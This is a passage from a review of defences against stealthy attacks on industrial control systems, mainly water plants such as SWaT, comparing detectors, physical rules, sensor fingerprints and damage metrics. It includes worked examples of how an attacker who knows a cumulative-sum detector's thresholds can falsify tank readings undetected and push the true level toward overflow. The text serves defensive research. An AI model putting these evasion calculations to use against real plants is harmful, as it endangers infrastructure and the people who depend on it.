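Other defences clean the input before it reaches the detector, for example by smoothing it or replacing it with the nearest plausible normal data. This can help a classifier if a small alteration has moved an attack across its decision boundary and the cleaning moves it back. In Pasikhani and colleagues' comparison, smoothing raised recall from 0.37 to 0.39. In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) reviewed defences for general computer networks and found that the projection method they examined worked only for specific attacks and datasets.

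Projection could even harm a detector trained on normal operation. It turns abnormal readings into similar normal ones, as Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker does, and so would remove the evidence of an attack. A reconstruction-based detector already measures the useful quantity, which is the distance between the original and cleaned readings.

### Rules that span several controllers

A constrained attacker can't easily satisfy a physical rule that involves readings from a controller they don't control. For example, Jia and colleagues list a SWaT rule that if the level of the stage 3 tank is 800 mm or less, at least one of the two stage 1 pumps must be on 12 seconds later. The tank level comes from one controller and the pump states from another.

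A single rule of this kind gives little protection, because an attacker can evade it with one false report. Suppose an attacker stops the stage 1 pumps and the stage 3 tank falls to 750 mm. If the attacker has compromised the stage 1 controller, they can report that a pump is on, which satisfies the rule. If they have compromised the stage 3 controller, they can instead report a level of 900 mm, so that the rule doesn't apply.

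Several overlapping rules are harder for an intruder to satisfy than one. If a stage 1 pump is on, the stage 1 tank should lose water, the flow meter after the pump should register the flow, and the stage 3 tank should gain water. A false pump state conflicts with several other readings, some of which the intruder can't change. The support vector machine that resisted crude signals also compared several tanks.

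Urbina and colleagues tested the value of linked readings on more than 200 gigabytes of traffic from a large US water facility with over 100 controllers. They found 4,310 pairs of signals with a highly significant correlation. For one closely related pair, they compared a model that used both signals with one that used a single signal. The attacker knew the detector completely but could falsify only one of the two signals. At the same false alarm rate, the two-signal model limited the attacker to a smaller undetected deviation.

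That restriction is essential because, in Jia and colleagues' study, the attacker could change actuator states throughout SWaT and check the result against the rules, and satisfied every rule.

Rules also need some tolerance. In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) check that the change in a tank's volume equals the inflow minus the outflow, to within 0.35 cubic metres an hour. An attacker who stayed just inside that margin could hide nearly 350 litres an hour. They acknowledge that the check doesn't cover an attacker who knows the equation and falsifies the readings and command logs together.

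### Sensor noise and test signals

Small differences in manufacturing give each sensor its own pattern of measurement noise. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) trained a support vector machine to recognise 44 sensors by their noise, including 21 from operating water testbeds, with an accuracy of 90% to 97%. A frozen reading has no noise, and a computed reading usually has the wrong noise, so either would reveal an attacker who didn't know about the check.

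An attacker who does know can avoid the check. Ahmed and colleagues concede that a replay contains the sensor's real noise, and that a powerful attacker could learn the noise pattern and add it to false readings. The check has some value against attackers who design readings to pass statistical tests. An abstract on CPS-VO, an online archive for research on cyber-physical systems, describes a related method that detected such attacks on SWaT.

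Fingerprints also have practical limits. Ahmed and colleagues recorded the level sensors while the water was still, because sloshing adds noise that changes with the state of the process. Even 97% accuracy could be too low for continuous use. If a plant checked 44 sensors once an hour and 3% of the checks gave false alarms, it would average more than one false alarm an hour.

Ahmed and colleagues propose detecting replay through a challenge and response, in which the plant makes an unpredictable change and checks whether the sensor responds. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry et al., 2016) applies the same principle to sensors that send out a signal and measure what comes back.

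A plant can also challenge the process itself by adding small random changes to its control commands. In the tank example, the level rises by 5 mm per time step while the intake valve is open. If the controller closes the valve a random zero to four steps late each time, the level peaks up to 20 mm higher. A replayed recording would show the wrong peaks. But an attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the tank could calculate the right ones. The changes also disturb the process, especially if the delays have to be as long as those in *Time Constant*.

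### Readings the attacker cannot rewrite

Authentication exposes changes made in transit, but not false readings that a compromised controller signs itself.

A separately wired sensor closes part of that gap. If a second sensor measuring a tank's level sends its readings to the detector over its own cable, an intruder in the controller can't change them. The plant might need such sensors only where a false reading could do the most damage, such as on a tank that can overflow. Evasion studies support this indirectly. Attackers generally did worse when they controlled fewer readings, and Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker mostly failed when the controller and the detector received the same data.

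An attacker who can reach the sensor could still tamper with it. Ahmed and colleagues note that in some plants, disconnecting a sensor or cutting its cable raises no alarm by default. Changing that default would be an easy improvement.

### Monitoring the network and the process together

False readings don't hide the connections that an intruder makes before falsifying anything. *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset for research on power grids, comes with an argument for three kinds of monitoring:

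- Network monitoring may reveal a new device on the network before it affects the process.
- Process monitoring can reveal a compromised device that confirms commands without carrying them out, even if its traffic looks normal.
- Monitoring the devices themselves may reveal altered firmware in advance.

*Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems* (Müller, Ziras and Heussen, 2022) compared classifiers that used only network data with ones that also used process data. Adding process data improved detection of every type of attack considered. In initial experiments, Lenz and colleagues found that a single model could detect attacks on both the network and the process about as well as separate detectors for each.

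Neither study tested an attacker who adapted to the combined detector. False values can travel in normal-looking traffic, so combined monitoring is more likely to catch an intruder exploring the network or taking over a controller than to detect well-computed false readings later.

### Changing settings unpredictably

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the detector's alarm threshold at random. Suppose the threshold for a residual is sometimes 2 mm and sometimes 6 mm. An attacker who doesn't know which applies must always stay below 2 mm to be certain of avoiding an alarm. The plant gets the frequent false alarms of the lower threshold only part of the time. An attacker willing to risk an alarm can still use larger errors, so the plant has to choose how often to use the lower threshold.

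Other moving-target defences change the network instead. BALLAST repeatedly changes the addresses of devices, after using a model of the plant to check that each change is safe. In an emulation of SWaT, it made an attacker's scan of the network 85% less successful. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues didn't test BALLAST against false readings, and an intruder who already controls the right device doesn't need to scan.

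### How much damage can an undetected attacker do?

Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector's model, test and thresholds and always stays just below the alarm level. Every detector then has zero recall, so recall can't show which is better. They instead ask how far the attacker can push the process.

In the tank example, the cumulative-sum test has an allowance of 2 mm. Suppose the level starts at 500 mm and rises by 5 mm per step, but the attacker reports a rise of only 3 mm. The detector predicts each level from the last reported one, so every residual is −2 mm and the running total stays at zero. After 60 steps the reported level is 680 mm and the true level is 800 mm, a hidden error of 120 mm.

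The errors add up because each prediction starts from the previous false reading while the real water level keeps rising. If a separately wired sensor gave the detector the true level at every step, the attacker could hide at most 2 mm with the same residuals.

Whether a hidden error does harm depends on the plant. In the SWaT tank that Urbina and colleagues used, the controller closes the valve when the reported level reaches 800 mm, and the tank overflows at 1,100 mm. The table applies these two levels to the example.

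| Test | Error hidden per step | True level when the valve closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, allowance 1 mm | 1 mm | 875 mm |
| Cumulative sum, allowance 2 mm | 2 mm | 1,000 mm |
| Cumulative sum, allowance 2.5 mm | 2.5 mm | 1,100 mm |
| Limit of 10 mm on each residual | 5 mm | never closes |

In the last row, the attacker reports a constant level. All four attacks evade the detector completely, but the first two cause no overflow. An attacker could do slightly better against the cumulative sum by starting with one large error, since the running total can rise to its limit of 10 mm. With an allowance of 2 mm, the first error could be 12 mm, and the valve would close at about 1,020 mm.

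Urbina and colleagues' metric plots this trade-off for each detector. The vertical axis shows the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate from a recording of normal operation:

E[T_fa] ≈ T / n

Here T is the length of the recording and n is the number of false alarms in it. Each threshold gives one point on the plot. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation at the same interval between false alarms.

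In 20 undetected attacks on the tank, averaging 40 minutes each, a test that judged each residual separately prevented an overflow only with very strict thresholds, which caused many false alarms. A test that used their cumulative sum prevented an overflow with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, or about eight a day. That interval is a rough estimate because the recording of normal operation lasted eight hours, long enough for only about three false alarms at that rate.

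The results for the water's acidity were less reassuring, because no model could indefinitely stop an attacker from pushing the pH below 5, which damages the membranes. The attacker needed less than three minutes with a linear model and more than five with the best nonlinear model. The extra time helps only if someone responds before the damage occurs. The comparison also covers only cases where false alarms came about every two minutes or more often, which is about 720 or more a day.

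The controller's program can also limit the damage. In a simulated power grid, an attacker manipulated an actuator that affects the grid's frequency. A controller that reacted only to the current error left the frequency far from 60 Hz, while one that also reacted to the accumulated error brought it back, even though the detector raised no alarm. This doesn't help against false sensor readings, and even a brief deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators.

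This way of measuring changes what counts as evasion. In the emulated C-Town network, one attack on a tank went unnoticed for 31 hours but didn't cause an overflow. Measured by recall, the attack was a complete success, even though it did little damage. Conversely, a detector with high recall may raise its first alarm only after the tank has overflowed.

An attacker may not need to avoid every alarm. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarms from attacks that raise them only as often as the detector's usual false alarms. In a plant that gets eight false alarms a day, operators might see nothing unusual during the second kind of attack.

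The metric is harder to apply to neural networks. Researchers can calculate the worst undetected reading for a simple predictor directly from the formula, but for an autoencoder they have to search for it, and a search that finds only small deviations may have missed a larger one. The metric also can't be used to bound the damage if the attacker controls all the sensors and actuators, because the false readings can then match the model exactly.

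### What the defences cost

| Defence | False alarms | Retrofitting | Delay and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | can rise as the detector becomes more sensitive | software only | new attack examples and retraining |
| Rules across controllers | when a rule is too strict or out of date | software, if the readings already reach one place | quick to check; engineers must revise the rules when the plant changes |
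| Noise fingerprints | when the process disturbs the noise | software only | needs a stretch of readings; new fingerprint for each replaced sensor |
| Test signals | when the process responds unusually | changes to the control program | disturbs the process; must wait for the response |
| Authentication | rejected messages if keys expire | new or upgraded devices | signing time; keys and certificates |
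| Separately wired sensors | when two sensors drift apart | new sensors and cables | calibration |
| Network and process monitoring | from both sources | network taps and more computing power | training data and tuning |
| Cumulative sum | about eight a day in the tank test | software only | new settings when the process changes |

Software defences can take hours to prepare. Jia and colleagues needed four to six hours on a laptop to generate one set of altered data, but only five or six minutes to train the second model.

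Devices in the plant often have little spare capacity, and Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues note that older ones may not cope with frequent authentication. On SWaT, a controller runs its program every 500 milliseconds, and they allow control messages 50 milliseconds to arrive. A detector that only receives copies of the readings doesn't delay these messages.

A cumulative-sum test and a few rules across controllers would be a sensible start for many plants, because they need little new equipment and researchers have tested both against attackers who knew about them. Separately wired sensors cost more, but a plant can first install them on the one or two tanks where an overflow would do the most harm.

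An alarm also has to lead to a response. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which the controller stopped using suspicious sensors and relied on a model of the process instead. A false alarm would trigger the same change, so the plant has to stay safe when it runs on the model alone.
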